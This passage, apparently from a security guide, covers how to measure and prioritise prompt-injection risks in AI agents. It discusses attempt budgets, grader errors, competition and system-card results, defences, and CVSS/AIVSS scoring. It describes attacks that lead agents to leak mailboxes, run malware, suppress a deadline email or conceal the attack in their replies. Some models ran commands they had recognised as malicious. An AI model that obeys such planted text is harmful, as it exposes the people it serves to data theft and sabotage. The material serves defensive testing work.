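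The ranking of two attacks can also change with the number of attempts. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, randomly altering letters worked less often than a specially trained attacker on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A red team that tries each attack only once could therefore discard the one that works better for an opponent who keeps trying.

Attempts are not independent when an adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt, which raises the chance that later attempts succeed. A safeguard that blocks a sender after three suspicious emails lowers that chance. The team should therefore measure success at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts, instead of calculating the rates for 10 and 100 attempts from the rate for one.

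### How automated graders err

Many tests use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and a single grading mistake can matter a lot in a small test. In *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, the security company NVISO tested a chatbot it had built, which relied on its model to stop ordinary users from opening documents or sending email. The grader marked 93.33% of the test cases as passed. A person who read the results found one successful attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. Those percentages fit a test of 15 cases, in which one error moves the result by almost seven points.

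False alarms are a bigger problem when successes are rare. A grader recognises some share of the real successes (its true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags some share of the failures (its false positive rate, FPR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the measured success rate will on average be:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

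If an attack works 1% of the time, a grader with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% would mark about 2.9% of attempts as successful. More than two-thirds of those would be false positives.

Repeated attempts make this worse, because a single false alarm among many attempts can make the whole test count as a success. With a false positive rate of only 0.1%, a grader would wrongly mark at least one of 1,000 failures as a success about 63% of the time. The results that Feng and colleagues predicted came from automated graders, so they may include such false successes.

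*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with 6,642 human judgements of responses to harmful requests. On a balanced sample, the graders did only slightly better than chance. An attack that relies on making many attempts looked strongest in one comparison, but had the lowest success rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Agreement between graders was little help, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

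The sample was hard to grade because people labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The graders would probably be more accurate on all responses, but red teams act on flagged responses, so errors there matter most. The researchers suggest collecting several flagged responses for each request before counting the request as a success.

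The company assistant's team can avoid much of this trouble by checking whether a marked phrase reached the outside address. A grader that reads only the assistant's reply could miss a leak that the reply conceals, or record a leak that didn't happen because the reply falsely claims that something was sent. Where the team does need a model's judgement, people should check a sample of both the successes and the failures.

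### When two success rates cannot be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they describe quantities that are meaningful to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They examine a published comparison in which a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation succeeded 89% of the time and an older method, GCG, succeeded 31% of the time. Generation Exploitation had generated 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for grading, while GCG had generated one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

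They then put harmful requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 50 times each, with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point difference means little, but a new attack should at least do better than simply repeating the request.

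The choice of goals can mislead as well. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how adult websites' subscriptions work, but answering it isn't a meaningful safety failure. The equivalent in an agent test would be counting a harmless email to a stranger and the theft of a whole mailbox as equal successes. CAISI recommends reporting results for each task separately for this reason.

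Grading errors can make equally vulnerable systems appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed exactly half the time on each of two systems, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The grader counts more failed attacks as successes on the first system and misses more successes on the second, so the measured success rates are 60% for the first and 46% for the second.

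Published attack success rates for the same model can differ greatly without contradicting each other. Anthropic reported a 1.4% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser with its newer safeguards. Its automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, but the 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that worked. Gray Swan's figure for the same model, 63%, is the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and it comes from different attacks. A buyer would learn almost nothing about which of two products is safer by comparing a per-attack rate for one with a 100-attempt rate for the other.

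Attack success rates also depend on the system around the model. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The company assistant's team therefore can't assume that its model provider's figure applies to its own system.

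### A test plan for the company assistant

The team can now write its tests. All of them use test accounts, invented documents and addresses that the team controls.

| Route | Entry point | Attacker's goal | Success check | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Email from an outside account | Get mailbox contents out | A marked phrase from another message reaches the team's outside address | One email and one request for a summary |
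| B | Forged contract in a folder that guests can edit | Make the assistant give a false deadline | The answer gives the planted date as the deadline | One question about the deadline |
| C | Ticket tool's description on a test server | Get confidential documents into a ticket | A marked phrase from a document reaches the test server | One ordinary request from an employee |
| D | Email from an outside account | Redirect later messages meant for a supplier | In a new conversation, the assistant sends the supplier's message to the team's address | One email, followed by one request in a new conversation |

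Route E, the image that leaks data when the assistant displays it, also starts with an email. The team can test it with a similar setup if the success check also detects requests to the team's web server.

For each route, the red team first tries simple attacks, then revises them based on what it sees. It develops the attacks on one set of emails, documents and requests and measures them on another, as CAISI did. Before measuring, it stops revising and picks its strongest attacks, then makes 200 attempts on each route. If it kept improving the attacks during measurement, the result would mix early failures with later successes.

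The number of attempts determines which attacks the team is likely to notice. The team needs about 3 / p attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, where p is the attack's success rate per attempt. For an attack that works 1% of the time, that is 300 attempts. The team would miss such an attack about 13% of the time with 200 attempts and 82% of the time with 20.

Suppose the tests produce the following results. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the last two columns assume independent attempts:

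| Route | Successes in 200 | Rate per attempt | 95% confidence interval | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2% | 0.5% to 5% | 18% | 87% |
| B | 20 | 10% | 6% to 15% | 65% | Over 99% |
| C | 10 | 5% | 2% to 9% | 40% | 99% |
| D | 2 | 1% | 0.1% to 4% | 10% | 63% |

The confidence intervals give the range of true rates that fit each result reasonably well. Those for Routes A and D overlap so much that the team can't say which attack works more often. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 2% from one of 1%, it would need roughly 2,300 attempts on each route. Running that many is probably not worthwhile if reviewers would examine the same permissions for both routes.

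The number of attempts a real attacker gets also differs between routes. In Route A, an outsider can keep sending emails until someone blocks them. In Route C, the vendor changes the description once, and every employee request is then another attempt. Twenty employees making five requests each would give the attacker 100 attempts a day. Route B has the highest success rate per attempt, but the forged contract matters only when someone asks about that deadline. If that happens three times, the chance of at least one false answer is about 27%.

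The team should save the exact attacks, the model version, the permissions and the rules for counting success with the results, so that it can repeat the test after a fix.

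## What have large adversarial tests found about where systems fail?

The company assistant's test plan compares four routes through one system, with 200 attempts on each. Researchers have run much larger tests, in one case with 1.8 million attempts, across dozens of models and scenarios. Their results are fairly consistent about which models and defences resist attack. They are much less consistent about which parts of a system fail, so they are a weaker guide to where a team should start its review before it has its own results. Some differences between routes reverse from one study to another, usually because the researchers set up the attacks or counted successes differently.

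### Direct and indirect injection

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. They tried to make an agent break its operator's rules, for example by getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. They could use direct injection or plant the attack in data such as a log entry. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the success rates:

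| Rule the agent broke | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopted a conflicting objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted text worked more often in every category with both figures. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, where it worked almost nine times as often. Prohibited actions are also the closest match to the harmful tool calls in Routes A, C and D.

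These rates are shares of user sessions, and a session can include several attempts, so the 27% rate doesn't mean a planted email has a 27% chance of working. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%, while the paper's overall rate is 12.7%. Participants also chose their own targets, so the two columns cover different mixtures of people, models and scenarios.

By contrast, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, found that direct attacks worked on more models than indirect ones. They gave agents a terminal to run commands in and tried to make each one install malware. Typing the instruction to the agent worked on 17 of 18 models (94.4%). For the indirect attack, they hid the instruction in a document as tiny white text on a white background, and an innocent user then asked a question that retrieved it. This worked on 15 of the 18 (83.3%). All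 15 also answered the user's question correctly, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

The studies' results differ partly because "direct" means different things in them. In the competition, a direct attacker was usually a user trying to get something the operator had forbidden. In Lupinacci and colleagues' test, the user told an agent with terminal access to run a command, which is what such an agent is built to do. Five models identified the command as malicious and still ran it.

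Lupinacci and colleagues also counted a model as vulnerable if an attack succeeded in any of up to 18 runs (six wordings, with up to three runs each). If the attack succeeded only 10% of the time, a model would still have an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable after 18 runs (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Routes with similar totals could therefore differ greatly in how easily they work, and a gap of two models out of 18 could easily be chance.

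The b3 benchmark, which Bazinska and colleagues built from their ten threat snapshots, doesn't show which entry points to review first either. Each of its six indirect entry points appears in only one scenario, with its own attack goal. For example, the attack through memory is meant to make a chatbot talk only about Winnie-the-Pooh, while the attack through a retrieved document is meant to make a legal assistant email protected witness details to an outsider. If one attack succeeds more often, the cause could be the entry point, the goal or the rest of the scenario.

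For the company assistant, who can use each route matters more. An attacker needs an employee's account or computer to type to the assistant, but needs only an email address to plant text in its context.

### Messages between agents

Lupinacci and colleagues also tested pairs of agents. The first agent could search documents but had no terminal. The second had a terminal and took requests only from the first. With all 18 models, the hidden instruction led the first agent to pass on the malicious command, and the second agent ran it. These models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4, the only three that had refused when they read the instruction in a document themselves.

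Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents, but differences in how the commands were worded could explain the results equally well. In the single-agent tests, the command came with suspicious wording that demanded immediate action or told the model to ignore what it knew. The second agent received only the command. A test in which a person sent only the command would help separate the two explanations.

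Splitting an assistant into one agent that reads email and another that sends it adds little security if the sending agent carries out any request the reading agent writes.

Giving a model a narrower tool can change which attacks work. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the attacks on three of the models (GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) after replacing the terminal with a tool that only ran ping, a program that checks whether another computer responds. The direct and document attacks still worked because the model added a second command after the computer's address and the tool passed both to the shell. The attack through another agent failed on all three models because the second agent kept only the address.

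Next, the researchers tried a tool built on find, a file-search program with an option to run other commands. All three models ran the malware again, including in the two-agent system. As the researchers changed the tool, this route went from working on every model to being the only one that failed, and then worked again. A reviewer who checked what each program's options could do would have caught the problem with find without testing any model.

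### Coding, tool use and computer use

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition that allowed only indirect injection. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final reply did not reveal the attack.

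In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted marketing message leads the assistant to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The company assistant's threat model doesn't include this route. The attack uses a stranger's email to hide a real deadline, whereas Route B uses a forged document to supply a false one. It also doesn't require any confidential data to leave the company.

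The success rates differed by setting:

| Setting | Scenarios | Success per attempt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Computer use (working a screen with mouse and keyboard) | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

The intervals are narrow because there were so many attempts, but they don't account for the choice of scenarios. There were only eight computer-use scenarios, so an unusually easy one could noticeably shift the average. The coding scenarios came from real transcripts, while the tool-use scenarios relied on simulated or prewritten tool results. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding rate is lower because real transcripts look more like the material in the models' safety training. If so, the differences in the table partly reflect how realistic the scenarios were.

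The order also changes with the model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%.

The concealment requirement lowered all these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the other criteria, so its overall rate was 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter met them and the published rate is 0.5%, which suggests that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The higher rates matter more to a company that would lose its mailbox whether or not the action was concealed.

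Other conditions favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which tool call they needed. The organisers also asked developers to turn off their external filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to attacks of this kind, but this goes too far because the rates average over everyone who took part. A few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes, and an attacker of their ability could beat the average.

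Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic tests its models against adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and browser use, and also runs a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for three Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced, gives these attack success rates:

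| Model | Computer use, single attempt | Browser use without safeguards | Browser use with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0% |

The browser figures are consistent with counts out of 148 test cases, such as 119 for Opus 4.6 without safeguards. If each case allowed several attempts, these figures aren't comparable with the single-attempt rates for computer use, so the table doesn't show that browsing is more vulnerable. Anthropic's safeguards cut Opus 4.6's browser failures by more than 90%, and a company that reaches the same model through its own software needs to check whether it gets them. Mythos Preview had no successful attacks in 148 cases, but that is still consistent with a true rate of about 2% (3 / 148).

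Differences between attack surfaces can shrink quickly from one model to the next. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test that VentureBeat reported, which made computer use look like the obvious priority. Computer-use attacks succeeded about forty times less often against Mythos Preview than against Opus 4.6. A team that ranked its components by Opus 4.6's results would have had to test again after switching to Mythos Preview.

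Later cards have mostly reported further improvement. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that worked, and attempts were independent, an attacker who used all 200 would succeed at least once in 56% of scenarios. The real figure is probably lower because some scenarios are much easier than others.

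Newer models don't always do better on every surface. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, released with Fable 5, scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on its coding and computer-use tests. Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 in agent tasks were in resisting injection in coding, computer use and browser use. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card. Gray Swan's benchmark gives some outside evidence, but the other results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

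### The choice of model

In the 2026 competition, the most vulnerable model failed 17 times as often as the most resistant one (8.5% versus 0.5%). Models failed only about twice as often in the most vulnerable setting as in the least vulnerable one. Changing the model could therefore reduce the company assistant's failures more than moving it to another setting, at least against attacks like these.

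Bazinska and colleagues designed the b3 benchmark to compare models. They recruited 947 people to play an online game in which they attacked the ten scenarios, with each player facing one of seven models. The players wrote 194,331 different attacks, and 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran the successful ones on all seven models and kept the 210 that worked best overall, seven for each scenario at each of three levels of defence:

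- At level 1, the model has a short system prompt (the developers' standing instructions) with few security rules.
- At level 2, it has a fuller system prompt and, where relevant, more harmless text around the attack.
- Level 3 goes back to the prompt from level 1 but adds a second check, in which the same model acts as a judge.

They then tested 34 models. Each model faced a scenario's 21 attacks at all three levels, five times each, which makes 10 × 3 × 21 × 5 = 3,150 responses. Each response gets a score s from 0 to 1 for how fully the attack achieved its goal, and the model's vulnerability score V is the average:

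V = (sum of all s) / 3,150

Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning turned on had the best safety score, both overall and at each level of defence.

The type of task mattered more. Bazinska and colleagues divide attacks by whether they arrive directly or indirectly, and by whether they affect the model's reply, its tool calls or both. Models that did well on one type sometimes did poorly on another. V weights the Winnie-the-Pooh attack and the leak of witness details equally, so the company assistant's team should pay more attention to the results for indirect attacks on tool calls than to the overall ranking.

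Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, generally improved security in b3, but it made two very small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, more vulnerable. Other tests found a weaker or less consistent effect. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly, and more reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, longer reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 from 20.0% to 17.8%. Turning reasoning on is probably worthwhile, but it won't make up for broad permissions.

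The size of a model was a poor guide to its security. Without reasoning, larger models in b3 did no better than smaller ones from the same family. With reasoning, the results were mixed:

| Family | Vulnerability scores, largest model first (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.28, mini 0.31, nano 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Pro 0.36, Flash 0.50, Flash-Lite 0.53 |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion parameters 0.44, 20 billion 0.45 |
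| Claude 4 | Opus 0.31, Sonnet 0.25 |

The largest Gemini model was clearly safer than the others in its family, but the larger Claude model was less safe than the smaller one. General ability predicts security somewhat better than size does. Bazinska and colleagues found a clear correlation, though their two most capable models ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation that could have been chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3).

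The b3 rankings depend partly on the attacks and scenarios. When the researchers used a language model to adapt the attacks to ten new scenarios, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.75. When they adapted those attacks back to the original scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, so rewording the attacks was enough to change the order. They report that 0.57 is higher than the correlation for about 90% of random rankings. With 34 models, it would be higher than for nearly all random rankings, so this check probably covered only about seven models.

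The b3 score also doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request would look perfectly secure. Like any threat snapshot, the benchmark leaves out the document search and the application's own controls. It also doesn't test the same boundary for every model, because commercial models often come with the provider's own filters, while Bazinska and colleagues ran the open models without any. They withheld the strongest attacks from the public version to prevent misuse, so a company that downloads it gets a much milder test. The withheld attacks scored 0.56 on average, and the published ones 0.18.

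Dziemian and colleagues quantified CAISI's finding that attacks on resistant models often work on weaker ones too. They took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in their competition and reran them on other models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

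Some attacks worked in other scenarios and on other models with hardly any change. In one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. Versions of this worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A team that found this weakness through email could easily waste time treating the same weakness in documents and tickets as two more problems.

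### Defences around the model

A component may seem less urgent if it already has a filter or a specially trained model. Nasr and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on that. Their adaptive attacks broke defences of four different kinds:

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% on the first two, up to 98% on RPO |
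| Training on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 100%, 96% and 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% on the first three, 71% on PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed Data Sentinel in every case, up to 95% on MELON |

The defences can't be ranked by these figures because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each developer's own test, and those tests had different tasks and definitions of success. Also, RPO and Circuit Breakers were built to stop jailbreaks, while the others were meant to stop prompt injection. PIGuard's 71% may mean it is somewhat harder to beat, but 71% is still a poor result for a component's only protection.

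Early test results can be misleading. MetaSecAlign's developers reported that 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against the model, but an adaptive search on the same benchmark raised the success rate to 96%. A reviewer who saw only the first figure could reasonably have given the model's handling of outside text a low priority for security review.

Filters have particular difficulty with instructions that sound like ordinary business. One attack got past the Protect AI filter with a note saying company policy required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. A genuine policy note could look the same, so a filter strict enough to catch the attack would also block legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

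The attackers in these tests had large amounts of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's confidence score for each attempt. Someone emailing the company assistant wouldn't normally get that feedback. The results show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but not how hard that would be in practice.

All 12 defences try to make the model resist hostile text or to detect that text. None restricts what the application can do after the model has been fooled, so the results are not evidence against controls that do, such as a list of permitted recipients or a read-only token. Those controls can also fail if a developer leaves a gap in the list or the token has more permissions than anyone realised. But a reviewer can find these faults by reading the settings.

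### Which differences recur

These studies consistently find that attacks succeed far more often against some models than others, and that a defence that does well against fixed attacks can fail when attackers adapt. The strongest models have become much more resistant since the 2025 tests, but the newer results still depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. These findings don't show which part of a particular company's system is weakest.

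The ranking of direct and indirect injection reversed between studies, and the ranking of tool use and computer use changed from model to model, so neither is a good reason to move a component up or down the review list. Lupinacci and colleagues' tool swaps are more useful evidence about components because they replaced one part and repeated the same kinds of attack. The swaps covered only three models, but the reason the result changed is clear, since an agent can't run malware through a tool that can't run it.

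Like b3, the company assistant's four planned tests change the entry point and the attacker's goal together, so a higher rate for the forged contract wouldn't prove that documents are easier to exploit than email. To compare entry points, the team should pick one goal, such as getting a marked phrase sent to its outside address, and plant the attack in an email, a shared document, a ticket and a tool description in turn. Each entry point should get 200 attempts with the same model and permissions. The red team should also spend equal time adapting the wording to each one, because an instruction that looks natural in an email may look odd in a contract.

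## How are test results turned into an order of review?

In the invented test results for the company assistant, the forged contract (Route B) has the highest success rate per attempt, followed by the plugin description (C), the mailbox leak (A) and the planted memory note (D). This would be a poor order of review because it ignores how often an attacker can try and how much harm a successful attack does. A stranger can send the assistant a hundred emails, and a stolen mailbox does far more harm than one missed deadline.

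The three main ways to produce a better order of review are to flag dangerous combinations of access, score each weakness for severity, and estimate how much loss each attack route is likely to cause.

### Structural rules

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. GitHub's official MCP server had all three by itself. It could open private code, read public issue reports that anyone can file, and use a proposed code change to publish what it found.

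Willison names 14 products where he saw leaks of this kind between April 2023 and February 2025. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the system. This is a good reason to review tools that send data and code that displays output early. But the list contains only cases that somebody found, so it doesn't show how often attackers target agents with these properties.

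Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do no more than two of these things in one session:

- process untrustworthy input
- reach sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant much like the company's. Its developers could let it read only mail from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or require a person to check any draft that isn't going to a trusted recipient. The last option suits the company assistant best, because employees want it to summarise strangers' emails and search their own.

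A team can apply the rule from its threat model alone, before running any tests. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, recommends the rule partly because adaptive attacks had just beaten 12 published defences. He also considers it broader than his own trifecta, which covers only data theft. Posting later as simonw in a thread about the article, he cautioned that having only two of the properties doesn't make an agent safe, because one that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without private data. For example, a stranger's email could get an agent to delete tickets.

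The company assistant as a whole has all three properties. Checking each route separately gives the team more to work with:

| Route | Untrusted input | Private data | Way out | Does the rule flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stranger's email | Mailbox | Email | Yes |
| B | Guest's document | Contract terms | None needed | No |
| C | Vendor's tool description | Shared documents | Ticket | Yes |
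| D | Email, then a memory note | Message meant for a supplier | Email | Only if the team treats memory notes as untrusted |
| E | Stranger's email | Mailbox | Image request | Only if the team treats displayed replies as a way out |

The rule doesn't catch Route B because the harm there is a wrong answer, and Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against misinformation in an agent's reply. The gap for Route D is easier to overlook. The rule applies within a session, but the planted note carries over to a later one, where the assistant seems to be reading only the employee's request and its own notes. A team that trusts those notes would count only two properties and approve the design.

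The rule also can't rank what it flags. If a company gives 30 agents access to a mailbox and outgoing email, it will flag all 30. The rule works better before testing, for deciding which designs need attention.

### Severity scores: CVSS and AIVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges and user actions it requires, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems, which is useful when scoring an agent that can pass an attack on to them. Scores of 9.0 to 10.0 are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

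Lakera, a security company that contributed to AIVSS, notes that CVSS measures severity but teams often treat it as a full measure of risk. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) adds an estimate of how likely attackers are to use a flaw, based on evidence such as available exploit code and past attacks. EPSS could help the team rank published flaws in its ticket plugin, but it has no data on the assistant's own email permissions.

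OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts a CVSS score for what an agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on 19 March. It was still the current version in July, according to Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*. The system has two formulas:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

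AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the amount that the agent's abilities add to the CVSS score. An assessor gives each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. The table shows the ratings from OWASP's tool misuse example, alongside a plausible set for the company assistant:

| Factor | What earns a 1 | Tool misuse example | Company assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
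| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 1 | 0.5 |
| Language | Natural language directly drives tool calls | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Acts on a wide range of signals from its surroundings | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves variably, with weak safeguards | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory across sessions | 0.5 | 1 |
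| Identity | Can take on different roles or permissions | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex arrangements with other agents | 1 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **9.0** | **5.5** |

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because prompt injections need little technical preparation and attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 (the default) for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial defences, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

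In the tool misuse example, an attacker injects instructions into an internet-facing agent, which then uses its code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4, which leaves a gap of 0.6 below the maximum:

AARS = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 ≈ 0.52

AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.00 ≈ 9.9

Older descriptions of AIVSS may give a different score. The formula Lakera gives averages CVSS and AARS, then applies the threat multiplier. If AARS is the sum of the factors, the same example scores (9.4 + 9.0) / 2 × 0.97, or about 8.9. Teams should record which version of AIVSS produced each score.

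### What AIVSS does to a ranking

The two formulas combine into one:

AIVSS = mitigation factor × [CVSS × (1 − a) + 10a], where a = (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

With a factor sum of 9 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, a is 0.873, and any difference between two CVSS scores shrinks to 12.7% of its original size. Unmitigated flaws that score 4.0 and 9.0 on CVSS come out at 9.2 and 9.9, both Critical. With these values, an unmitigated flaw needs a CVSS score of only 1.8 to be rated Critical.

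The effect is weaker for less capable agents. With the company assistant's factor sum of 5.5, the same 5-point gap shrinks to 2.3 points. But every unmitigated flaw with a CVSS score from 3.5 to 7.7 would still be rated High. Assessors rate the factors separately for each vulnerability, so two flaws in one agent can have different factor sums, though many of the ratings will probably match.

The mitigation factor can affect a score more than the flaw itself. A strong mitigation caps any score at 6.7 (Medium), and a partial one caps it at 8.3 (High). With a factor sum of 9, partly mitigated flaws all score between 7.2 and 8.3 and strongly mitigated ones between 5.8 and 6.7, so the band depends almost entirely on the assessor's opinion of the defences. OWASP calls the factor's 0.67 floor provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

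Neither formula uses a measured success rate. Once the red team has a working attack, the threat multiplier is 0.97 whether that attack succeeds in 1% of attempts or 10%. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 and a factor sum of 9, moving from a theoretical attack to a working one raises the result from 7.3 to 9.4. Later successes do not raise it further, although a good adaptive test could help an assessor decide whether to rate a mitigation as strong.

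OWASP's own examples show the compression clearly. It scores one scenario for each of ten core risks, assuming a working exploit and no effective mitigation:

| Severity band | Scenarios by CVSS score | Scenarios by AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

OWASP warns that AIVSS can substantially change the order that CVSS gives, but only one pair changes places in these ten examples. Cascading failures move from just below identity impersonation to just above it, and both end up rated Critical.

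A small scoring judgement can still move a scenario into a different severity band. OWASP scores a scenario in which an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals at 7.1 (High). It gives the scenario the full point for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goals. But under the rubric, the full point is only for agents that can alter tools or control flow, or write and run code. Half a point would be a reasonable reading and would lower the score to 6.7 (Medium).

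### The case for AIVSS, and decision trees

OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equal, so a 9.4 and a 9.7 are equally urgent. It also tells them not to average scores, because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. This advice is sensible, though the formula adds and multiplies ratings as if their steps were equal.

The compression is also easier to defend when a company is comparing agents. A modest flaw in an agent that can run code across the company may well need review before a worse flaw in a read-only chatbot, and assessors have to write down the reasons when they score the ten factors. AIVSS is much less useful for choosing between four routes through the same assistant.

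Westcott objects that most organisations lack the expertise to use AIVSS and couldn't keep the scores current. He counted 555 stable releases of the coding agent Codex between 1 January and mid-July 2026. If only 3% of them changed its risk enough to matter, a team would have had to score the same vulnerability about 17 times. His employer, Spektion, sells software that monitors running programs, but any ranking that depends on what an agent can do does need repeated rescoring. Westcott is wrong that AIVSS requires a published CVE. A team can calculate a CVSS score for its own design flaw, and OWASP's ten scenarios have no CVE numbers.

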